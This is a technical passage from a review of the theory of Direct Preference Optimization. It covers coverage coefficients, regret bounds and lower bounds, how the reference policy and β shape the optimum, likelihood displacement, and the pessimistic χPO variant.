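$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}_h(s,a)}.$$

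Both policies act in the same environment, so its transition probabilities cancel and the trajectory ratio is the product of the action ratios. If a model makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than the reference does, the whole response becomes $1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000$ times as likely. Such a policy is not extreme, because at $\beta = 0.1$ this ratio corresponds to an implicit reward of only 0.98.

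The state-action coefficient is never larger than the trajectory coefficient. The probability of a state-action pair is a sum over the trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio of their corresponding terms. The state-action coefficient can be much smaller when many paths meet in the same states. Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of 20 junctions, and both turns lead to the same next junction. The state is the junction number. The reference policy turns left half the time, and the comparison policy always turns left. Then $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$, while $C_{\text{traj}} = 2^{20}$, or about a million. A thousand runs of the reference policy contain about 500 left turns at each junction, but the chance that any run turns left at all 20 is about 0.1%.

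If a route's reward is the sum of the rewards for its turns, the learner can still predict the reward of the all-left route, because it needs only 20 numbers, one for the advantage of turning left at each junction. When rewards are measured relative to the average run, the squared error for that route is at most 20 times the average squared error on the reference policy's runs.

### Why bounds for DPO use whole responses

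Annotators compare complete responses, so maximum likelihood controls only the error in the total reward, and errors at different steps can cancel. They may no longer cancel under a policy that combines the steps differently from the data. The token-level identity does not remove this difficulty, because it also concerns totals over whole trajectories. The usual proof therefore treats each trajectory as one action, and its regret bound depends on $C_{\text{traj}}$.

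Recent bounds still take this form. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give the regret of DPO as of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max} R^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For each policy they average the whole-response ratio over the policy's own responses, and $C^{\max}$ is the largest such average in the class. Their methods also use ratings of how much better the preferred response is. Accurate ratings can remove the exponential dependence on $R$, but $C^{\max}$ stays in the bound for the basic versions of these methods.

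Xie and colleagues discuss the same issue for coverability, the smallest coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning has guarantees that depend on the state-action version. Xie and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that algorithms based on the DPO loss need the trajectory version.

They add that the difference does not matter for text. The state in the token-level process is the prompt and every token so far, so only one path leads to each state, and the last state-action pair is the complete response. The two coefficients are therefore equal. They would also be equal for the robot if its state recorded all its earlier turns, because $C_{\text{sa}}$ would then be $2^{20}$ at the last junction. A theorem that needs only state-action coverage is therefore no easier to apply to a chatbot than one that needs trajectory coverage.

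### Comparisons that reveal nothing

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that state-action coverage can be useless when labels compare whole trajectories. Their hard case has one state and two actions, and only the last two steps matter. In terms of the robot, the data and two possible reward functions are:

| Last two turns | Share of the data | Total if left turns earn 1 | Total if right turns earn 1 |
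|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| left, right | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| right, right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each turn appears half the time at each junction, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$ for the best policy under either reward function. But every run in the data earns a total of 1 under both functions, so annotators split evenly in either case, and the learner can't tell which function is true however many comparisons it sees. Any policy's expected totals under the two functions add up to 2. The best policy for each function earns 2 under that function, so the learner's policy falls short by at least 1 under one of them. If the data recorded the reward for each turn, a single run would be enough to identify the true function.

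The general theorem covers every $C > 1$ and every $H \ge 2$. For any algorithm, some problem with a state-action coefficient of at most $C$ gives an expected shortfall in true reward of at least order $\min\{C-1,\,1\}$, regardless of the number of comparisons $n$. When the trajectory coefficient is at most $C$ instead, the lower bound is of order $\min\{C-1,\,\sqrt{(C-1)/n}\}$, which shrinks with more data, and an algorithm from the same paper nearly matches it for large $n$.

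Zhan and colleagues conclude that feedback on trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from than feedback on steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cites the lower bound as showing that trajectory coverage is essential for learning from offline preferences. The theorem supports a narrower claim because it allows the dataset to come from any distribution over trajectories.

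### Recovering guarantees from state-action coverage

Jia and colleagues assume that the data come from a Markov policy, one whose choice of action depends only on the current state. Their central lemma concerns any function $f(\tau)$ that is a sum of bounded terms, one for each state-action pair in the trajectory. If $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are both Markov, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\text{ is at most of order }\; H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

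If $f$ is the error in total reward, a small error on the data implies a small error under $\pi$, and the error bound is multiplied by a power of $H$ instead of a product of $H$ ratios.

The proof has to rule out large errors that cancel. Suppose $f$ is close to zero on nearly all of the data, and consider a state that the reference policy often visits. Under a Markov policy, what happens after this state is independent of what happened before it, given the state. If the error accumulated before the state varied much from run to run, the same later errors would be added to different earlier ones, and some totals would be far from zero. So the accumulated error must be nearly the same in almost every run, and the later error must nearly cancel it. States without this property are rare in the data, and $\pi$ visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the reference policy does. Along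 the remaining states, the accumulated error is fixed at each step up to a small amount, and these small amounts add up over the trajectory instead of multiplying.

The constant in the proof is 7,425, so the lemma is more informative about growth with $H$ than about small cases. For the robot, $7{,}425\,H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$ is less than $2^H$ only when there are at least 29 junctions.

Jia and colleagues apply the lemma to DPO, whose implicit reward is already a sum over actions. They obtain a regret under $J_\beta$ of order

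$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic and that preferences follow Bradley-Terry on total reward, which is a sum of rewards for state-action pairs. Both trajectories in each pair come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The candidate policies are Markov and include $\pi^*_\beta$, and no trajectory has a log-ratio larger in absolute value than $V_{\max}/\beta$. Coverage must hold for every candidate, as in the global condition of the previous section, but only for state-action pairs.

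Jia and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier analyses of DPO as potentially exponential. Its size depends on $\beta$, because the limit on log-ratios already keeps $C_{\text{traj}}$ below $\exp(V_{\max}/\beta)$. With $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that bound is about 22,000. If $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$, the new factor $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$ is smaller than this bound only when trajectories have at most 22 steps, even ignoring the constant. At $\beta = 0.05$ the bound is about 485 million, and the new factor is smaller for up to about 620 steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level text the state-action coefficient essentially reduces to the trajectory one, so the improvement does not apply to ordinary language models.

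### How both results can be true

| | Lower bound of Zhan and colleagues | DPO theorem of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | comparisons of whole trajectories | comparisons of whole trajectories |
| Reward | sum over steps | sum over steps |
| State-action coverage | best policy | every candidate policy |
| Source of the data | any distribution over trajectories | one Markov policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
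| Objective | true reward, $J$ | regularised reward, $J_\beta$ |
| Shortfall as $n$ grows | may stay constant | falls as $1/\sqrt n$ |

The conclusions are opposite because the data come from different sources. In the hard case, the second turn is always the opposite of the first, although the state does not record the first. No Markov policy behaves like this. A Markov policy that turned left half the time at each junction would produce all four endings equally often, and comparing left-left with right-right would soon show which turn earns the reward. The difference in coverage does not explain the opposite conclusions, because the stronger condition also holds in a two-step version of the hard case, where every policy has a state-action coefficient of at most 2.

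Adding the previous turn to the state would make the hard dataset Markov. But the data would then contain no left turn from the state "turned left before", so $C_{\text{sa}}$ would be infinite for a policy that goes left twice. The same trade-off applies to text. Any distribution over responses is Markov when the state is the whole history, but $C_{\text{sa}}$ is then as large as the trajectory coefficient.

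A developer could create the hard dataset by accident, by pooling equal numbers of runs from one agent that always turns left and then right and another that always turns right and then left. Each agent follows a Markov policy, but no single Markov policy would generate the pooled data. Counting how often each action occurs in each state would suggest good coverage, so a developer who combines runs from several agents also needs to check which actions occur together in the same run.

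### Agents with compact states

The distinction between the coefficients matters again when different histories lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues mention robotics, where a state can describe the present situation without the path to it. Some software agents could work similarly. Suppose a coding agent must make ten independent edits and sees only the current files before each one. The reference policy picks at random from the remaining edits, and the comparison policy follows one fixed order. The trajectory coefficient is $10!$, or about 3.6 million, but the state-action coefficient is 1,260 because many orders of editing produce the same files.

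An agent built on a language model often reads a transcript of everything it has done, so its policy depends on the whole history and the coefficients coincide again. The reward must also be a sum over the compact states and actions. A penalty for each slow test run fits this form, but an annotator's irritation at reading the same explanation twice does not. Tools must respond deterministically, because otherwise the identity behind the DPO loss fails regardless of coverage.

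### Typical responses and extreme ones

For text, it makes more difference how the theory summarises trajectory ratios, since the maximum can describe a response that the policy almost never gives. Suppose a policy makes 200 two-way choices and picks the first option 60% of the time, where the reference picks it 50% of the time:

| Measure of the trajectory ratio | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest ratio for any trajectory | $7 \times 10^{15}$ |
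| Average over the policy's own trajectories | about 2,550 |
| Ratio for a trajectory with 120 first options, the expected number | 56 |
| Share of the policy's trajectories with a ratio of at least 10,000 | 3.5% |

The average is the kind of coefficient that Viano and colleagues use. It is far below the maximum but still grows exponentially with length. The last row is a value of the coverage profile, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define as

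$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

They study next-token training, not DPO, and ask how well a model trained on $n$ sequences covers the distribution that produced them. The KL divergence over whole sequences can grow in proportion to their length $H$. Even in a class of models with a single parameter, for any method of selecting the model, there is a data distribution that makes the divergence at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least 1/4. Yet for models with a fixed number of parameters and known features, their bound on the coverage profile under maximum likelihood grows only with the logarithm of $H$. In a graph reasoning experiment with three sequence lengths, the final divergence rose linearly with length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length.

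This advantage can depend on the optimiser. Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce a coverage profile that worsens in proportion to $H$, and that normalising the gradients removes the dependence on $H$.

They also replace length with a measure of how much the next token varies given the text before it, because most tokens are nearly determined by their context. If only 20 of the 200 tokens in the first example left a real choice, a ratio of 1.05 at each would multiply to 2.7 instead of 17,000. But training may change the probabilities of those 20 tokens by much more than 5%, and doubling each one would give a ratio of about a million.

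A coverage profile could loosen part of a regret bound for DPO. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses, with the error measured relative to its average there, and suppose no error exceeds $E$ in size. Responses with a ratio below $N$ contribute at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon}$ to the comparison policy's average error, and the rest contribute at most $E$ times their share. With the figures in the table and $E = 1$, the rest contribute at most 0.035. But the regret also depends on reward errors on the trained model's own responses. Even if the comparison policy seldom gives responses with extreme ratios, the trained model may often give responses that are rare under the reference policy and have overestimated rewards.

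## What does the choice of reference policy change?

Most of the proofs so far use $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the denominator in the DPO loss, as the policy from which $J_\beta$ penalises departures, and as the source of the responses that annotators compare. One model can fill all three roles, but each role needs a different assumption, and the responses in real datasets often come from other models.

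### The denominator, the anchor and the source of the data

| Role of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | What the role requires | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator in the loss | a positive, computable probability for every compared response | the implicit reward is undefined |
| Anchor of $J_\beta$ | good responses that are not too rare, given $\beta$ | even $\pi^*_\beta$ earns little reward |
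| Source of the data | frequent enough examples of what $\pi^*_\beta$ and the trained model write | errors in the implicit reward go unnoticed |

In DPO, the model in the denominator is always also the anchor. If a developer puts a model $q$ there, the ideal result of training is proportional to $q\exp(r^*/\beta)$, which is the best policy under an objective anchored at $q$.

The responses in the preference data can come from a distribution other than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Song and colleagues call the data source $\mu$ and note that only some earlier work equates it with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their coverage theorems assume that the two are equal. With unlimited data, $\mu$ does not affect the ideal result, provided that it gives every response some probability and the policy class contains $\pi^*_\beta$. With finite data, maximum likelihood controls the error on responses from $\mu$, so the coverage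 coefficient has to compare a policy with $\mu$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Data from a better model can therefore give worse coverage. In the running example, the reference gives the poor, fair and good responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the data come instead from a stronger model, with probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still gives the poor response 21.5% of the time, so the coverage coefficient rises from 3.2 to 21.5. Only about 2% of the pairs compare the poor response with a different one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy almost always gives the good response, so the stronger model's data give better coverage, with a coefficient of 1.1 against 10 for the reference's data.

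A KL penalty offers little protection against errors in the implicit reward when the data come from a distribution $\mu$ that differs from the reference policy, because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference rather than near the data. Suppose the reference gives a response 10% of the time, but $\mu$ never produces it. The implicit reward for that response could be wrong by any amount, yet a policy that always gave it would incur a penalty of only $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

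A common remedy is to fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO begins, which Rafailov and colleagues say the original DPO paper recommended. This brings the reference closer to the data, but it also changes the policy that DPO regularises towards and affects how likelihoods change during training.

### How far $\beta$ lets the policy move

If true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the partition function lies between 1 and $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

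$$\exp\left(-\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \exp\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

a range that Huang and colleagues also give. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the upper limit is about 22,000. The optimal policy gets close to it only when good responses are rare under the reference. Suppose good responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0:

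| Total reference probability of good responses | Total probability under $\pi^*_\beta$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 957 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 50% | 11,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 21,600 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 22,000 |

In the last two rows, the best policy under $J_\beta$ almost never gives a good response. Its regularised regret is still zero, so a bound on that regret cannot show that the reference policy was poor, even with perfect labels.

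Halving $\beta$ squares the limit, to about 485 million, and raises the optimal policy's success rate in the one-in-a-million row from 2.2% to 99.8%. But if training wrongly treats a bad response as good, it can multiply that response's probability by the same factor. So a smaller $\beta$ compensates for a weak reference only if the implicit reward is accurate on rarer responses.

The other option is to use a stronger reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that this improved DPO only when the reference was compatible with the model being trained, and that results were sensitive to how large the penalty was. A reference from another model family may write good answers in a style that the trained model rarely uses, so the penalty would pull the trained model towards that style as well as towards better answers.

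### When the optimum ranks a pair the wrong way round

A weak anchor can also leave the preferred response in a pair less likely than the rejected one. Write $\delta_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$ for a policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred response, and $\Delta r^*$ for the difference in true reward. The formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*_\beta} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}.$$

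The optimum therefore does not rank the preferred response first whenever $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \le -\Delta r^*/\beta$. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* bases its argument against DPO on this condition.

Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A to B, so that $\Delta r^* = 1$, but the reference gives A only 1% of the time and B otherwise. The reference log-odds are −4.6, and the outcome depends on $\beta$:

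| $\beta$ | $\Delta r^*/\beta$ | Log-odds of A under $\pi^*_\beta$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| 0.218 | 4.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.4 | 99.6% |

In the paper's measurements of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, the condition for a correct ranking failed on 45.5% of pairs at $\beta = 0.1$. The average of $\Delta r^*/\beta$ was only 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7.

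The figure of 0.20 implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean annotators split 50.5 to 49.5. The scores are therefore probably not on the log-odds scale the theory uses. But correcting the scale would not remove the problem. If the reference log-odds are roughly normal, a reward difference of 1 on every pair would still leave about 37% of pairs ranked the wrong way.

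The log-odds vary so much because they compare the probabilities of whole responses. If tokens typically have probability one half, an answer 67 tokens longer has a log-probability about 46 lower. Any particular long answer is therefore less probable than most short ones, whatever its quality. The 45.5% does not measure how often the model answers badly, because that also depends on the total probability of good answers. Suppose a model could write 100 phrasings of a correct answer with probability 0.5% each and one wrong answer with probability 5%. A pairwise check would rank the wrong answer above every correct phrasing, yet the model would be right ten times as often as wrong.

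### Is DPO or the objective at fault?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that DPO and two-stage training optimise different objectives whenever the condition fails. The paper accepts in its appendix that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*_\beta}$. But it argues that the loss on a pair keeps falling as the log-odds of the preferred response rise, so DPO should raise them beyond their value under $\pi^*_\beta$.

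The labels that favour B limit how far DPO raises the probability of A. In the example, they make up 27% of the labels, and the loss on them rises as A becomes more likely. At $\pi^*_\beta$, the difference in implicit reward is 1 and the average loss over all labels is 0.58. Raising the difference to 2 increases the average loss to 0.66. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, the DPO loss is therefore lowest at $\pi^*_\beta$ for any reference that gives both responses positive probability. If every label favoured A, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, even with a good reference.

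The paper acknowledges that two-stage training with a perfect reward model would reach the same policy. It considers the wrong ranking the right trade-off in that case, and adds that a developer could diagnose the problem and adjust $\beta$ or the reward model. A developer using DPO can also compare the two log-probabilities in each pair and lower $\beta$. If the wrong ranking is a fault, it comes from the objective that both methods share.

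Correcting the ranking can lower $J_\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ in the example, the policy that maximises $J_\beta$ scores 0.031 and the reference policy scores 0.010. A policy that gives A and B equally often scores −0.31, although its true reward of 0.5 is about seven times that of the optimal policy. Someone who wants the higher true reward has reason to object to the choice of $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but not to the DPO identity.

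In practice, when the reference favours the rejected response, DPO's training signal can weaken before the model learns to prefer the chosen one. The weight on a pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}))$, which equals one half when training starts at the reference and shrinks as the model's log-odds for the chosen response rise above the reference's. With $\beta = 1$, reference log-odds of −3 and current log-odds of −1, the weight is only 0.12, although the model still gives the rejected response more probability. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

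Whether this is premature depends on the goal. In their example, the implicit rewards differ by 2, which corresponds to 88% agreement among annotators. If 73% agree, the optimum $\pi^*_\beta$ has log-odds of −2 and the model has already moved too far. If 95% agree, the optimum has log-odds of about 0 and the model has not yet moved far enough.

### Adding a margin or clipping the reference

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a bonus to $J_\beta$ for high log-odds on the preferred responses. The resulting loss is

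$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bonus. The model has to exceed the reference log-odds by an extra margin, which is larger for pairs that the reference finds improbable. The paper proves that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one in every pair. That cannot hold if the dataset contains both labels for the same pair, as Bradley-Terry data eventually will. A second version turns the bonus into a hard constraint, but the paper studies it only in theory.

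The formula also needs rescaling for real text. If a response has 200 tokens, each with probability one half, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{60}$. With a margin of that size, every pair would get the maximum weight throughout training.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 32.6% against 28.9%. A second experiment deliberately spoiled the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset. Both methods then started from the spoiled model and trained on the remaining pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

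| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs on which the condition failed | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better, but it still scored 6 to 10 points below the 34.0% it reached with the ordinary reference. During training, the share of pairs that had improved on the reference but were still ranked wrongly rose at first under both methods. It then fell quickly under CPO, while many pairs stayed in that state under DPO. The experiment changed the anchor, the starting point and the amount of training data together, so it does not isolate the effect of the anchor.

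Yuan and colleagues make a smaller change, replacing $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max\{0, \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\}$. The loss is unchanged when the reference already favours the preferred response; otherwise, the reference counts as neutral. Their method, HyPO, is unrelated to the method of the same name by Song and colleagues. They argue that a better reference would not make clipping unnecessary, because about 45% of pairs had negative reference log-odds even when the reference was a model already trained on preferences.

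In a test with identical settings, the clipped version won 55.9% of comparisons against DPO and raised the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response was more likely from 55.9% to 60.4%. The full method, which adds a better reference and a constant margin, beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four AlpacaEval figures for two Llama-3 models. Clipping alone beat DPO by 4.7 points. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* also tested a clipped reference, which did much worse than CPO (23.9% against 34.0%), so the size of the benefit seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

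Clipping the reference log-ratio below at zero breaks the link between policy and reward. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference log-odds for A against B are −3, and 73% of annotators prefer A. The clipped loss uses a reference log-ratio of 0 when the label favours A, but 3 when it favours B. With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives a policy that chooses A 64% of the time, while $\pi^*_\beta$ chooses it 12% of the time. The implicit-reward difference is then about 3.6 instead of the true 1, so a regret bound for DPO under $J_\beta$ does not carry over to the clipped loss.

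The change also discards useful information when the reference is right and the label is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify severe label noise, because it pushes hardest on the pairs where the reference disagrees with the label.

### Why both likelihoods can fall

DPO often makes the preferred responses in its dataset less likely, along with the rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the drop in preferred responses "likelihood displacement" if the loss steadily decreases at the same time. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both likelihoods also dropped on test data, so the effect is not confined to pairs the model has trained on. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

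Rafailov and colleagues explain part of the fall from the reference policy. By the definition of KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The left-hand side is the mean implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference policy. It starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If the reference policy has been trained to imitate the preferred responses, those responses are typical of its output, so their average implicit reward must fall too. In experiments on Reddit summaries, the average implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, though the gap between them widened. Without supervised fine-tuning, the averages showed little trend, and the average for preferred responses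 stayed above zero.

Song and colleagues object that the preferred responses seldom have the same distribution as the reference policy's. It is more natural, they argue, to assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference. The fall can happen under that assumption too. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, these are the averages for the optimal policy itself:

| Responses | Average implicit reward under $\pi^*_\beta$ |
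|---|---|
| All responses from the reference | −0.24 |
| Preferred response in each pair | −0.06 |
| Rejected response in each pair | −0.43 |

Both likelihoods have fallen on average, and the regret is zero. The preferred response in a pair is often only the fair one, or even the poor one, and the optimal policy moves probability from these towards the good response. When reward differences are small compared with both $\beta$ and 1, the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses is approximately

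$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*)}{2}\left(\frac1\beta - \frac1{\beta^2}\right),$$

which is negative whenever $\beta$ is below 1. Developers commonly use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

The identity holds for every policy that differs from the reference, good or bad, so it does not explain where the lost probability goes. Song and colleagues attribute this to generalisation. In their three-response example, with the reward weights corrected as before, the quality of the unseen best response can be inferred from the features. The better of the two compared responses falls from 33% to 1.1%, the other falls to 0.01%, and the rest of the probability goes to the unseen response. They add that a small error could move the probability to a response with nearly the same features as the best one, which would do little harm.

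The same mechanism can cause overoptimisation. In Huang and colleagues' earlier case, the comparisons do not show which of two rare responses is excellent. At $\beta = 0.03$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the common response with reward 1/2 falls from 50% to 0.06%, and the worthless response that annotators compared with it almost disappears. About 99.9% of the probability goes to one rare response. The model's average reward is almost 1 if training picked the right reward and almost 0 if it picked the wrong one. The likelihoods of the compared responses and the loss are the same in both cases.

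### When is a fall harmless?

*Unintentional Unalignment* calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. It reports that catastrophic displacement can happen even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token responses.

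The size of the fall in a response's probability gives a partial check on whether training has gone beyond the optimum. The optimal policy $\pi^*_\beta$ never divides a response's probability by more than $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, which is about 22,000 at $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so a larger fall means that training has overshot. A smaller fall does not rule this out. In Huang and colleagues' example, the common response's probability falls by a factor of about 860 even when the model has learned to give a worthless answer, far below the limit of $3 \times 10^{14}$ at $\beta = 0.03$.

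Developers who track only the likelihoods of dataset responses cannot tell whether the model is moving towards better or worse answers. To find out, they have to sample new responses from the trained model and have someone judge them.

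## Can the method be altered to need less coverage?

DPO could fail on poorly covered data because the comparisons contain too little information for any method to do better, or because DPO uses them badly. Huang and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They change one line of the DPO loss and prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover, even if the data don't cover other responses.

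### Acting on a low estimate

Suppose a learner must choose one of three responses, and the data place their true rewards in these ranges:

| Response | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |

A learner that relies on the best estimates picks C, which annotators have rarely compared with other responses and which may be worth −0.5. A pessimistic learner picks B, the response with the highest lower limit. If the ranges are right, B is at most 0.7 worse than A. C might be much better than both, and pessimism doesn't guarantee that B will be close to it.

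To state this for policies, let $L(\pi)$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true reward $J(\pi)$, and let $\hat\pi$ maximise $L$. Then $J(\hat\pi) \ge L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\tilde\pi)$ for any comparison policy $\tilde\pi$, so

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\tilde\pi) - L(\tilde\pi).$$

The right-hand side contains only the underestimate for the comparison policy, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents as a general lesson. This is why a pessimistic method needs only single-policy coverage rather than global coverage. Huang and colleagues call single-policy coverage the gold standard for fixed data, as does *SquareχPO* (2025), a differentially private and robust version of their method.

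A guarantee of this kind also implies that the trained policy cannot be much worse than the reference policy once there are enough data, because the reference policy covers itself perfectly. DPO lacks this guarantee, as the earlier example with two rare responses showed.

### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

Computing a reliable range for every response is impractical for a language model. Huang and colleagues use a penalty instead, chosen to grow with the possible error. Let $e$ be the error in the implicit reward and $\varepsilon$ the average squared error in reward differences on pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as before. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

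$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi,\,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|e(x,y_1) - e(x,y_2)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar C(\pi)\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \bar C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence of $\pi$ from the reference equals $(\bar C(\pi)-1)/2$, where $\bar C(\pi)$ is the averaged coverage coefficient from earlier sections. Penalising this divergence therefore penalises a policy for favouring responses whose estimated reward may be wrong.

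This danger can be present even when the KL divergence is small. The earlier policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 9.5% of the time has a KL divergence of only 1, but its $\bar C$ is about 9,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, its average reward error could be as large as 0.95, while its KL penalty would be only 0.1.

The method, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation (χPO), uses the mixture of $\chi^2$ and KL penalties described earlier, which preserves the link between policy and reward. Its loss replaces the logarithm in DPO with $\phi(z) = z + \log z$:

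$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\text{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)\right].$$

The clip limits the difference to between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, where true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Multiplying the logarithm in $\phi$ by any constant between 0 and 1 leaves the guarantee unchanged.

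For ratios well above 1, $\phi(z)$ is close to $z$, so raising a response's probability ratio from 10 to 20 adds about $10\beta$ to its implicit reward. The same increase adds $0.7\beta$ under DPO. The optimal policy for the new objective can therefore raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. When $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

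This caution means χPO improves less on a weak reference model. If good responses make up one in 1,000 of the reference's output, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ produces them 96% of the time under DPO's objective and less than 1.1% of the time under χPO's. A developer who wants good responses more often from χPO has to lower $\beta$, which is safe only if the comparison data justify it.

### Bias against overoptimisation

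The proof begins as DPO's does. Maximum likelihood makes $\varepsilon$ small, and the trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the new penalty. Huang and colleagues then measure every policy's reward relative to the reference policy's and obtain, up to constant factors,

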